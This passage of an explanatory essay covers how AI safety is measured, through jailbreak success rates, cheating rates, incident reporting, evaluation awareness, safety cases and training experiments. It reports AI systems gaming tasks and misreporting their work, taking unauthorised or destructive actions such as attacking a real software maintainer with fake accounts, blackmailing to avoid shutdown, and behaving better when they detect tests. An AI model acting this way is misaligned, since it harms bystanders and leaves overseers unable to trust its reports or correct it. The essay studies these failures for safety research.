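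Cheap search could also strengthen the case for redesign, by showing managers a cost that used to be hidden. In an invented example, developers add 100 vulnerabilities a year to a product, and a redesign that takes 1,000 hours would prevent 70% of them. Searches find all types equally well:

| | Found each year without the redesign | Hours per fix | Hours of fixing saved each year | Years to recover the 1,000 hours |
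|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI search | 20 | 10 | 140 | 7 |
| Cheap search | 90 | 10 | 630 | 1.6 |
| Cheap search and cheap fixes | 90 | 1 | 63 | 16 |

The redesign prevents 70 vulnerabilities a year in every row. The manager would see 14 fewer fixes before AI search and 63 fewer with cheap AI search. The legibility gap is therefore much narrower, and the redesign pays for itself within two years.

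If AI also makes fixing cheap, the savings almost disappear and patching looks even better. The Glasswing figures resemble the middle row, since checking and fixing are still slow. That may not last, because OpenAI included suggested fixes with its 81 Firefox bugs. The last row also leaves out users who never install a patch, and Google's figures suggest that attackers are increasingly exploiting flaws of that kind. AI might also make redesign cheaper, which would shorten the payback time in every row.

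Memory errors are one class of bug from the surge that already looks worth preventing. They make up about two thirds of the roughly 95 CVEs listed on Anthropic's November dashboard, and most are buffer overflows. Anthropic's choice of projects affects this share, and memory errors are relatively easy to confirm because they often crash the program. Still, a maintainer who has received a dozen reports of memory errors has a list of specific bugs that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented.

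Searching for bugs with AI can also produce evidence that earlier prevention worked. Many of the models' attempted attacks on Firefox failed because of defences Mozilla had already built into the browser. Such failures normally go unnoticed, but Mozilla could see which defences had stopped an attack and count how often they did.

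## AI safety measures built on observed failures

When a chatbot gives a harmful answer, its developers usually can't fix a faulty line of code the way PHP's developers did, because the chatbot's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training. Instead, they give the model many tasks and record how often it misbehaves. Most published statistics on AI safety are therefore *failure-based metrics*, which come from failures people have already seen or from tests modelled on them.

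### Where the figures come from

An *attack success rate* is the share of attempts to bypass a model's safeguards that succeed. In spring 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, and the testing company Gray Swan held a public contest in which people made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successes, or 3.4%. That is the rate per attempt, and attackers can try more than once. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the most resistant model in its November 2026 contest failed in 0.3% of attempts. At that rate, if attempts are independent, someone who makes 1,000 of them has about a 95% chance of at least one success.

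Testers also give models ordinary-looking tasks and record how often they break the rules. In its cybersecurity tests, UK AISI counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the task's scope or did something the rules prohibited. Five models tried to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, at 67 of 475 runs, according to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). UK AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because a second AI model searched the records for cheating and may have missed some. Asking the models would have been less reliable, since Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that they often failed to admit what they had done.

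Rates from *audits*, in which testers look for bad behaviour, are harder to compare. Anthropic warns that it deliberately searched for interesting failures and often tailored the scenarios to particular models. A different model may score better only because nobody found the version of the scenario that would have made it fail.

Companies usually publish a *system card* with each new model, and many cards compare the model's failure rates with those of an earlier model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), for example, reported signs of deception in 2.1% of the reasoning model's responses, against 4.8% for its predecessor, o3. That is a 56% reduction in the deception that OpenAI's monitor could recognise.

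### Incidents that companies must report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" since January 2026. These include deaths or injuries after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it. They also include a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. Developers have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if someone is in imminent danger. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The act's code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the kind of harm.

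Such reports are more like CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities than a test score, because nobody divides their number by the amount of use. If people used a model twice as much and reported 50% more incidents, incidents per use would fall by a quarter.

A legal definition can also leave out a serious warning. In July 2026, during a UK AISI cybersecurity test with live internet access, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says the attempt caused no real-world harm. For that reason, and because the model deceived a stranger rather than its developer, the episode probably falls outside California's definition. UK AISI and Anthropic published accounts of it anyway.

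The number of known incidents, like the number of known vulnerabilities, depends on how hard people search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 141,000 test transcripts that found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other people's systems. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other cases as serious. Because Anthropic reported how much it had searched, its count of four is more informative than most incident totals.

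Totals from public posts are harder to interpret. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 unverified reports of misbehaving AI agents. An AI classifier rated 41% of them as doing negligible harm, and nobody knows how many tasks those agents completed without trouble. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects better-documented cases, none of which involved an agent effectively disabling a monitor or erasing the evidence. That is somewhat reassuring, but an agent that did erase the evidence would be the least likely to appear in such a catalogue.

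### Gray Swan's cheating rates

Gray Swan launched its tracker on 1 December 2026. One of its 17 tests measures *reward hacking*, in which an AI agent satisfies a task's checks without doing the job properly, or crosses a boundary to finish it. An *agent* is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using software tools. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

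Gray Swan put 20 models through 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, repeated every variant five times, and averaged the results:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
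| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The large differences are real, at least on these tasks, but the small ones may be due to chance, since the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

The score is an average over 25 scenarios, so each is worth four percentage points. A model scores 4% if it cheats every time in one scenario and never in the others, or if it cheats in one run out of 25 in every scenario. A developer could probably fix a single bad scenario by training on it, whereas a low rate of cheating everywhere suggests a more general tendency. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, so readers can partly tell the two patterns apart.

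The choice of scenarios matters just as much. If Gray Swan added a 26th scenario in which GPT-6.2 Astra always cheated, that model's score would rise from 0.8% to 4.6%, above both Claude models in the table. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tied on Gray Swan's scenarios, but *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that on a benchmark still in development, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%.

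Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them, and it pays for the public tests itself. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, under a written conflict-of-interest policy.

### How a failure rate differs from a bug count

A failure rate avoids some of the worst faults of a fix count:

| | Count of fixed vulnerabilities | Failure rate of an AI model |
|---|---|---|
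| Denominator | None | Number of test runs |
| Effect of testing half as much | Usually falls | Stays about the same, but is less certain |
| Effect of preventing a whole type of failure | Falls, so the team seems less productive | Falls, so the team looks better |
| Effect of fixing only known cases | Rises | Falls |
| Failures nobody thought to look for | Missing | Missing |

The third row shows the most important difference. A team that trains a model never to cheat gets full credit for its 0% failure rate. The legibility gap is therefore smaller for AI failure rates than for fix counts, if the test covers the failures the team prevented.

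But a narrow fix can earn the same credit. Suppose there are 100 equally common situations in which a model might cheat, and a test covers 25 of them. The developers can train the model on tasks like those in the test or make a broader change:

| | 25 tested situations | 75 untested situations | All situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| After the narrow fix | 2% | 20% | 15.5% |
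| After the broader change | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The narrow fix gets the better test score, but users would see three times as much cheating as after the broader change. As in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a developer who is paid or praised for the score has a reason to concentrate on the tested situations, even if nobody intends to game the test. Keeping the test items private helps, but a developer who knows roughly what the test covers can still train on similar tasks.

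Testers can miss some failures because of how they set up a test. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, in which agents that rarely cheated alone cheated most of the time after seeing a teammate cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A company that tested only single agents could correctly measure a rate near 2% and still have little idea of what would happen when it deployed a team.

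A rate also counts every failure equally unless testers score severity separately. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports UK AISI's warning that the consequences of cheating could grow even if its rate stays constant, because more capable models could do more harm and be harder to catch.

Somebody must also decide what counts as a failure. When peralice first read Fable 5.2's flagged runs, the automatic graders seemed to be making mistakes, but a closer look showed that they were right and the model had misdescribed its own solutions. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) tries to avoid such disputes by planting shortcuts in the tasks and using software to detect when an agent takes them. This makes the count more reliable for the planted shortcuts, but an agent may still find others.

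### What a falling rate can mean

A new model that cheats less than the old one may be safer, or its developers may have fitted it to the test. It may also have recognised that it was being tested, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*. A program like PHP doesn't become safer while someone is running a fuzzer on it, but an AI model may behave better when it detects a test.

peralice tested this with one added line, which told the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. In an environment that tempts models to take a shortcut, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. Without the line, then, the newer model cheated 40% less than the older one, and with the line it cheated 87% less. A company could publish either figure as its improvement. peralice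 calls the results very tentative, since they came from a couple of days' work and this comparison used a single environment.

Knowing about a test doesn't always make a model behave better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose improved its results substantially, and telling it a false purpose made them worse. peralice's line may have worked because it mentioned the agent's behaviour, which reveals much of the purpose. Either way, a test score can be too high or too low, depending on what the model thinks the testers want.

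UK AISI's investigation of the July incident shows how hard it is to separate these explanations. Its agents attempted the same cybersecurity challenge 122 times, and UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that ten runs included unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those runs to Mythos 5, out of 43 that the model made (21%).

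Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then replayed the attack with simulated tools, so that no model could reach the internet. They started just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model uses to continue a long task, adding up to 16 pieces of information which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 samples.

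The same model usually gave the right answer when asked. With enough of the added information, it classified an attack as out of scope and harmful to a real person. Six of the seven models in this part of the study frequently attacked in situations where they classified attacking as harmful. A question-based safety test would therefore have scored these models much higher than a test of their actions.

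Opus 5.5, a newer model, was the exception and didn't attack. But Järviniemi and colleagues noticed that its reasoning more often mentioned that someone might be testing its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend). Models that wrote this generally did not attack, so the researchers think awareness of being tested may explain part of the improvement. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagreed about whether training or awareness was responsible.

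One check would be to compare old and new models only in runs where neither mentioned a test. If the newer model still attacked less, training would be a more likely explanation. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and the runs without any mention may differ in other ways. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. If later models recognise simulations even more often, this kind of test will become less informative as models become more capable.

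A model's belief that it is in a simulation doesn't justify dismissing its behaviour, because that belief can be wrong. Mythos 5 repeatedly said that its targets were simulated when they were real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model correctly says that it is in a simulation.

### Problems that leaders can see

Even an accurate measure could do harm if it persuades a company to release a model too early. Wei Dai, who writes on the philosophy of AI, made this argument in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* in November 2025. A problem is *legible* in this sense if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to allow a release until someone has solved it. It is illegible if they might go ahead because they don't see or understand it. (The legibility gap in software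 security concerns credit for work, whereas Wei Dai is writing about the problems themselves.)

If leaders wait only for the problems they can see, solving those problems brings the release forward and leaves less time for the rest. Suppose that researchers will solve a visible problem in year 6 and a hidden one in year 10:

| | Release | Years in use with the visible problem unsolved | Years in use with the hidden problem unsolved |
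|---|---|---|---|
| **Leaders wait for problems they can see** | | | |
| No extra work | Year 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Visible problem solved two years sooner | Year 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Hidden problem solved two years sooner | Year 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Leaders come to understand the hidden problem | Year 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Leaders release in year 3 regardless** | | | |
| No extra work | Year 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Visible problem solved two years sooner | Year 3 | 1 | 7 |

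Wei Dai concludes that making hidden problems visible is worth more than directly solving either hidden or visible ones. A public score, such as a cheating rate, makes one problem very visible. By this argument, lowering the score could do harm if leaders treat a low number as permission to release while other dangers remain.

The lower part of the table illustrates the most common objection in the replies to the post, where several readers doubted that leaders would wait at all. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's Grok chatbot had called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders release anyway, work on visible problems makes the product safer without hastening its release. Wei Dai answered that the argument then applies to whichever problems would hold up a release. The argument still holds in that form, but it may cover few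 problems. Wei Dai's examples of what most companies would wait for were a model that helps with bioweapons on request or openly wants human extinction.

Other readers objected that legibility is a matter of degree. Wei Dai acknowledges this in the post and treats legibility as binary for simplicity, but the simplification affects the conclusion. Leaders may only half understand a problem until researchers try to solve it and show how hard it is. One reader gave the example of jailbreak defences, whose repeated failures could strengthen the case for caution. Solving a visible problem can also be a step towards solving a hidden one. Wei Dai attributes a version of this argument to Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models from human feedback, and would respond by asking whether some even less visible problem deserves the effort more.

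The post also gives no example of an illegible problem, which makes its argument hard to test. Wei Dai explained that readers would probably not understand one or would dismiss it, and later published a list. Problems may also be neglected because they don't matter much, and one reader worried that the argument would draw scarce researchers away from urgent work.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

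Some failures are too rare to turn up in a test but likely to happen once millions of people use a model. If testers put 1,000 questions to a model once each and see no failures, the rule of three only bounds the failure rate at about three in 1,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to learn more from a test that finds no failures.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a safe answer on one occasion and a harmful one on another. Jones and colleagues estimate the probability p that each question produces a particular harmful answer. They can do this even if the answer never appears, because a model assigns a probability to every possible piece of text. They then look at the riskiest questions in the sample. In their experiments, the highest p among n questions approximately followed

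ln(1/p) = K / n^c

where K and c are constants that they estimate from the test. In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 questions has a 1 in 100 million chance of producing the harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in a million chance. The number of zeros has fallen from eight to six, or by a quarter. The formula predicts that it will fall by another quarter each time the number of questions grows tenfold:

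| Questions | Highest chance of the harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 100, tested | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000, tested | 1 in a million |
| 10,000, forecast | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000, forecast | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1,000,000, forecast | 1 in 340 |

The testers would almost certainly have seen no failures in their 1,000 questions. But a company that expects a million similar questions can now estimate that at least one of them would get the harmful answer about once in every 340 times it was asked. The company can then act before anyone has seen a failure, which it couldn't do if it only counted incidents.

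Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts against larger samples and found that they worked for up to about a thousand times as many questions as the test had used. A company that tests 1,000 questions and then answers a billion would have to extrapolate a thousand times further than that. The method also assumes that users' questions come from the same mix as the test questions, and an attacker can easily break that assumption. If people start asking in a language that the test left out, the riskiest questions may follow a different curve. Because someone must first name the harmful behaviour, the method can forecast failures on new questions only if they are of a known kind. A model that recognises the test would also distort the forecast, because the probabilities would describe how it behaves under test.

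### Arguments about what nobody has seen

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators of nuclear power and other dangerous industries have long asked for them. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, described four kinds of argument that an AI developer could make:

| Argument | Claim | What could undermine it |
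|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model can't cause a catastrophe | A better prompt, a new tool or a more capable version |
| Control | Outside safeguards would stop it | A gap in the safeguards |
| Trustworthiness | It wouldn't cause one even if it could | A model that behaves well only in tests |
| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge it safe | Advisers that share its faults |

A safety case can credit prevention directly. For example, a developer might argue that an agent can't attack strangers because it has no internet connection. Reviewers could verify that the connection is absent rather than count attacks that didn't happen. Similarly, after the July incident, UK AISI said that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave well, and it began strengthening its own.

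A safety case fails if one of its premises is false. In the four cases Anthropic found in its transcripts, the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. A safety case that relied on Claude having no internet access would have looked strong but been wrong, much like the seL4 proof that left out processor timing.

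Trustworthiness arguments have a further weakness. Their evidence comes largely from behaviour in tests, so all the doubts about Opus 5.5's good record in the replays also apply to them. A control argument depends less on the model's intentions, but somebody still has to imagine how the model might get past the safeguards, which is as hard as writing the scenarios for a benchmark.

People can also write a safety case to justify a decision they have already made. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) examined the loss of a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. According to the review, the people responsible had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. An AI company that set a release date before writing its safety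 case could easily do the same.

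## AI training experiments that compare narrow fixes with broader prevention

In the invented experiment, a narrow fix beat a broader change on the test but not in use. Anthropic has run a real experiment much like it. In 2025 the company put AI models into fictional dilemmas. In one, a model with access to a company's email learned that an employee was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Some models blackmailed him by threatening to expose the affair. Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time, according to *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's summary of a longer technical report with the same title. In that report, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of training models not to do this.

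### Training on cases like the test

Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The test score was the average rate of misbehaviour in three dilemmas, which gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. Both models had finished *pretraining*, the first stage in which a model learns to predict text, before Anthropic published the dilemmas, so the dilemmas could not have been in their pretraining data.

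For the narrow fix, Claude wrote tens of thousands of new dilemmas with a similar structure. Kutasov and colleagues then trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model had resisted the temptation. This training helped surprisingly little, but it worked much better when the model in the transcripts also reasoned about its values before declining.

For the broader measure, they used conversations in which a person asks for advice about an ethical dilemma. In one, the security architect of a power grid wants automated defences to act more often without human approval, because attacks are outpacing the staff. The AI faces no temptation itself and only has to give good advice, so these conversations look very different from the test. The sizes below are in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words:

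| Training data | Size | Misbehaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, model declines | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | 3% |
| The same, larger set | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The last two kinds of training led to similar test scores, but the models differed on a separate automated audit, which covers many more kinds of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like the test did not improve the audit results, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score of those compared. The broader training also needed only about a twenty-eighth as much text.

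Anthropic's released models followed a similar pattern. The company trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations very different from those dilemmas, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model to get the broader training. They call the narrow approach risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general. If leaders took the low blackmail rate as permission to release the model, the fix could do harm in the way Wei Dai described.

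But the advice data differed from the narrow data in both its breadth and its answers, all of which Claude had rewritten to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that rewriting, the advice data only reduced misbehaviour to 19%, which is worse than the simplest narrow fix. So using broader situations helped little on the test unless the answers were also well reasoned. Breadth still seems to matter for the audit, where the advice data did better than even the 85 million tokens of well-reasoned dilemmas.

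### Documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues think the blackmail came from a gap in the safety training. At the time of Claude 4, that training consisted almost entirely of chats in which the model had no tools. A model running a company's email had no relevant safety training, so it relied on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. In line with this, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

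They therefore tried to change those expectations directly. They took a model that had only been through pretraining and trained it on invented documents about the constitution, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and on stories about AIs that behave well. They then gave it a short course of ordinary chat training. Its blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% for a model trained without the documents and stories. (These figures are for blackmail alone and a different starting model, so they aren't comparable with those in the table.) Many of the stories showed an AI setting boundaries or staying calm in ordinary difficult conversations, and the material was not designed around blackmail or the other test dilemmas.

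The models that remembered more of the constitution also tended to blackmail less, so they had probably learned to do more than recite it. But like Opus 4.5, they still gave different answers when asked what they thought than when asked what Claude would think.

The improvement also lasted through *reinforcement learning*, a later training stage that rewards a model for good results. Kutasov and colleagues trained four versions of a Haiku-sized model this way, and the versions that started better behaved stayed ahead. However, they chose exercises that rewarded harmless behaviour. They don't claim that the documents would stop a model from learning to cheat if later training rewarded cheating, which is the problem that Gray Swan's tracker measures.

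Evaluation awareness makes Sonnet 4.5's results harder to interpret. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the model's measured misalignment unexpectedly dropped to 0% in Anthropic's existing alignment tests, and *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* attributes this to the model recognising that it was being tested. This may also partly explain its near-zero blackmail rate. Training on thousands of artificial dilemmas could teach a model to recognise tests. Training on the advice conversations seems less likely to do so, but evaluation awareness could also have affected the audit that favoured them.

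What a model writes doesn't always show whether it believes it is being tested. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) translated Claude Opus 4.6's internal activity into ordinary language and found cases in which the model believed it was in a test but didn't say so.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

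A developer can also act before the model learns anything harmful. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with knowledge related to biological weapons. They focused on *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and retrain. Safeguards added to such models after pretraining often fail because a little more training can undo them.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models of the same design from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and on 550 billion tokens of text. They left the text unfiltered for one model. For another, they removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, which was 8 to 9% of the documents. For a third, they used a gentler filter in the last stage of training, with a small AI model rechecking flagged documents. The filtering took less than 1% of the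 computing needed for training.

The filtered models did no better than chance on biology questions answered without seeing a list of options, and they had no measurable loss of general ability. For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues gave the unfiltered model a safeguard called *circuit breaking*, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. Filtering and circuit breaking worked about equally well before anyone tampered with the models.

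They differed much more after retraining. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, more than ten times what safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working even when the models were retrained on ordinary Wikipedia articles, so a company that adapted such a model for a harmless purpose could remove the safeguard by accident. Training on the same articles taught the filtered models nothing new about biological threats.

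Filtered models could still use a passage containing the answer if it was supplied with the question. Circuit breaking helped with this, so combining it with filtering gave the best defence, but every defence failed against retraining together with a supplied passage. Retraining for 10,000 steps is not a large obstacle in itself, since it took about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues think attackers would have more trouble getting good training text. The dataset used in the study, along with its related tests, cost over $200,000 to produce.

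### What models read about AI

Filtering may work less well for behaviour than for knowledge. A developer can remove most detailed facts about a virus because they appear in few documents, but a model can pick up rudeness or deceit from almost anywhere. O'Brien and colleagues cite other studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate, perhaps because a model has to know what bad behaviour is to avoid it.

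In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) compared removing bad examples with adding good ones. They used O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model as a baseline and trained three others of the same size, changing only the text about AI. One was trained on almost no text about AI. The other two were trained on all the usual text plus about 1% invented documents, which showed AIs behaving badly in one model's training data and well in the other's.

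The test had 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad option. In one, the AI is designing its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to itself. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from articles, podcasts and textbooks on AI safety. The invented documents covered only the situations in the article questions, which here include the podcasts, so the textbook questions showed whether the effect carried over:

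| Text about AI | Bad choices, article questions | Bad choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Usual amount | 45% | 40% |
| Almost none | 31% | 22% |
| Usual amount, plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Usual amount, plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing text about AI. The article result alone is weak evidence of prevention, because the training data included about 2,800 documents about similar situations for each article question. The textbook result is better evidence. However, the same model wrote both sets of questions in the same format, so the two sets are much more alike than Anthropic's advice conversations and blackmail test are.

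The evidence that bad examples do harm is mixed. Removing the usual text about AI helped, but extra documents about badly behaved AIs made no difference to the textbook answers. All four models then had the same training in following instructions and avoiding harm. After that training, the model with extra bad examples did better than the baseline, and the model with good examples kept most of its advantage. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model with good examples made the bad choice on 9% of article questions, compared with 34% for the baseline.

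That difference doesn't show that early training beats late training in general, because the safety examples in the later stage dealt mainly with toxic text and dangerous requests, while the test was about deception and seeking power. Later training on those problems might have removed much of the difference. The good examples also failed to prevent *emergent misalignment*, in which a model that learns one narrow kind of unsafe behaviour starts to misbehave more widely.

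Tice and colleagues found that developers don't have to add the good examples from the start. Another model saw them only in an extra billion tokens at the end of pretraining. After the later training, and without the instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, it made the bad choice 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had seen good examples throughout. All the models with good examples scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on a set of general ability tests, so adding the examples may make models slightly less capable.

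### Narrow fixes that carried over

Some fixes for particular failures work beyond the tests that prompted them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 one type of failure at a time, such as deception, flattery or giving in to jailbreaks. The agents searched the literature, proposed a training method and trained a model for about half an hour. They tried to improve the model's scores on several public tests at once without making it less capable.

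They succeeded for all ten types of failure. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours with the same tests, and the researchers' methods did worse than the agents' best.

The apparent conflict with the Sonnet 4 result may come from differences in how the two studies tested fixes. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on one kind of dilemma and wanted it to behave better in general. Chen and colleagues' agents used several tests to work on one type of failure, and a fix for deception counted as carrying over if it reduced deception elsewhere. In software terms, their fixes were closer to removing a vulnerability class than to patching one bug. Using several tests may also have helped, since a trick that worked on only one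 of them would have gained the agents little. Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training sensible for a narrow problem, such as a single known jailbreak.

Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026), another Anthropic researcher, was less encouraging, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This judgement is based on experience rather than an experiment, but it comes from a team that investigates why Anthropic's models misbehave.

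The two accounts can both be right. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training generalizes much further than other training, but not that it generalizes far enough, and they chose their examples because those methods had worked surprisingly well. By May 2026, Anthropic had used the methods in every model released since Opus 4.5 and reported that its models no longer blackmailed anyone in the original test. If Anthropic trained Mythos 5 the same way, the training did not stop the model from attacking a real software project in July.

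### Seeing what would have happened

All these experiments have an advantage over studies of software security, because an AI developer can train two copies of a model in the same way except for one measure, then give both the same test. Google could not go back to 2019 and write Android's new code in C++ instead, so it could only estimate how many memory errors Android had avoided. A company could pay two teams to write the same program in different languages, but the teams would differ in skill and make different design choices.

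A company that pays for a comparison model can count the bad choices a preventive measure avoided, as it would for a fix. On the 1,503 textbook questions, Tice and colleagues' baseline made about 600 bad choices and the model trained with good examples made about 90, so the good examples prevented roughly 510 bad choices on that test.

Chance can still affect the comparison, because two training runs on the same data can turn out differently. Tice and colleagues could afford only one run of each kind. A difference of 34 percentage points is too large to dismiss as chance, but they couldn't tell how much of the small loss in general ability came from the added documents. They could find out by repeating each run a few times, at several times the cost.

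Each model that Tice and colleagues trained took about 20,000 hours of processor time, which would cost $40,000 at an assumed price of $2 an hour. The largest commercial models are orders of magnitude bigger, and a company is unlikely to train a second one from scratch to measure the effect of a safety measure. It can save most of the money by training one model and copying it late in the process for the comparison. The extra billion tokens at the end of pretraining were about 1/550 of the text, so that stage needed only about 36 hours of processor time if time rises in proportion to text. Researchers can also share a baseline, as Tice and colleagues did.

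Late copies can't show what filtering achieves, though. That requires a model that never trained on the removed text, so a developer has to train one separately from the beginning. The deepest measures are therefore the most expensive to evaluate at full size. For now, the evidence on them comes from models far behind the best, which can't carry out long tasks or use tools well enough for researchers to test them as agents. Kutasov and colleagues used commercial models, but these were already old when the paper came out.

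Comparisons of paired models also capture only the failures that a test can detect. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer would score 46% on their original biology test, where guessing among four options should give 25%. A model with no knowledge of biology might have appeared to have a lot, so they dropped the questions that other AI models could answer from the options alone. Tice and colleagues' test has a different weakness, because the model chooses which action to take but never carries it out. Mythos 5 could classify an attack as harmful and still carry it out.

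A company could avoid artificial tests by releasing two versions of a model to randomly chosen users and comparing what went wrong. For common failures, this might take days. But suppose a safety measure halves the rate of a serious failure from one in a million uses to one in two million. The company would need nearly 50 million uses of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and people using the less safe version would suffer about twice as many failures during the test.
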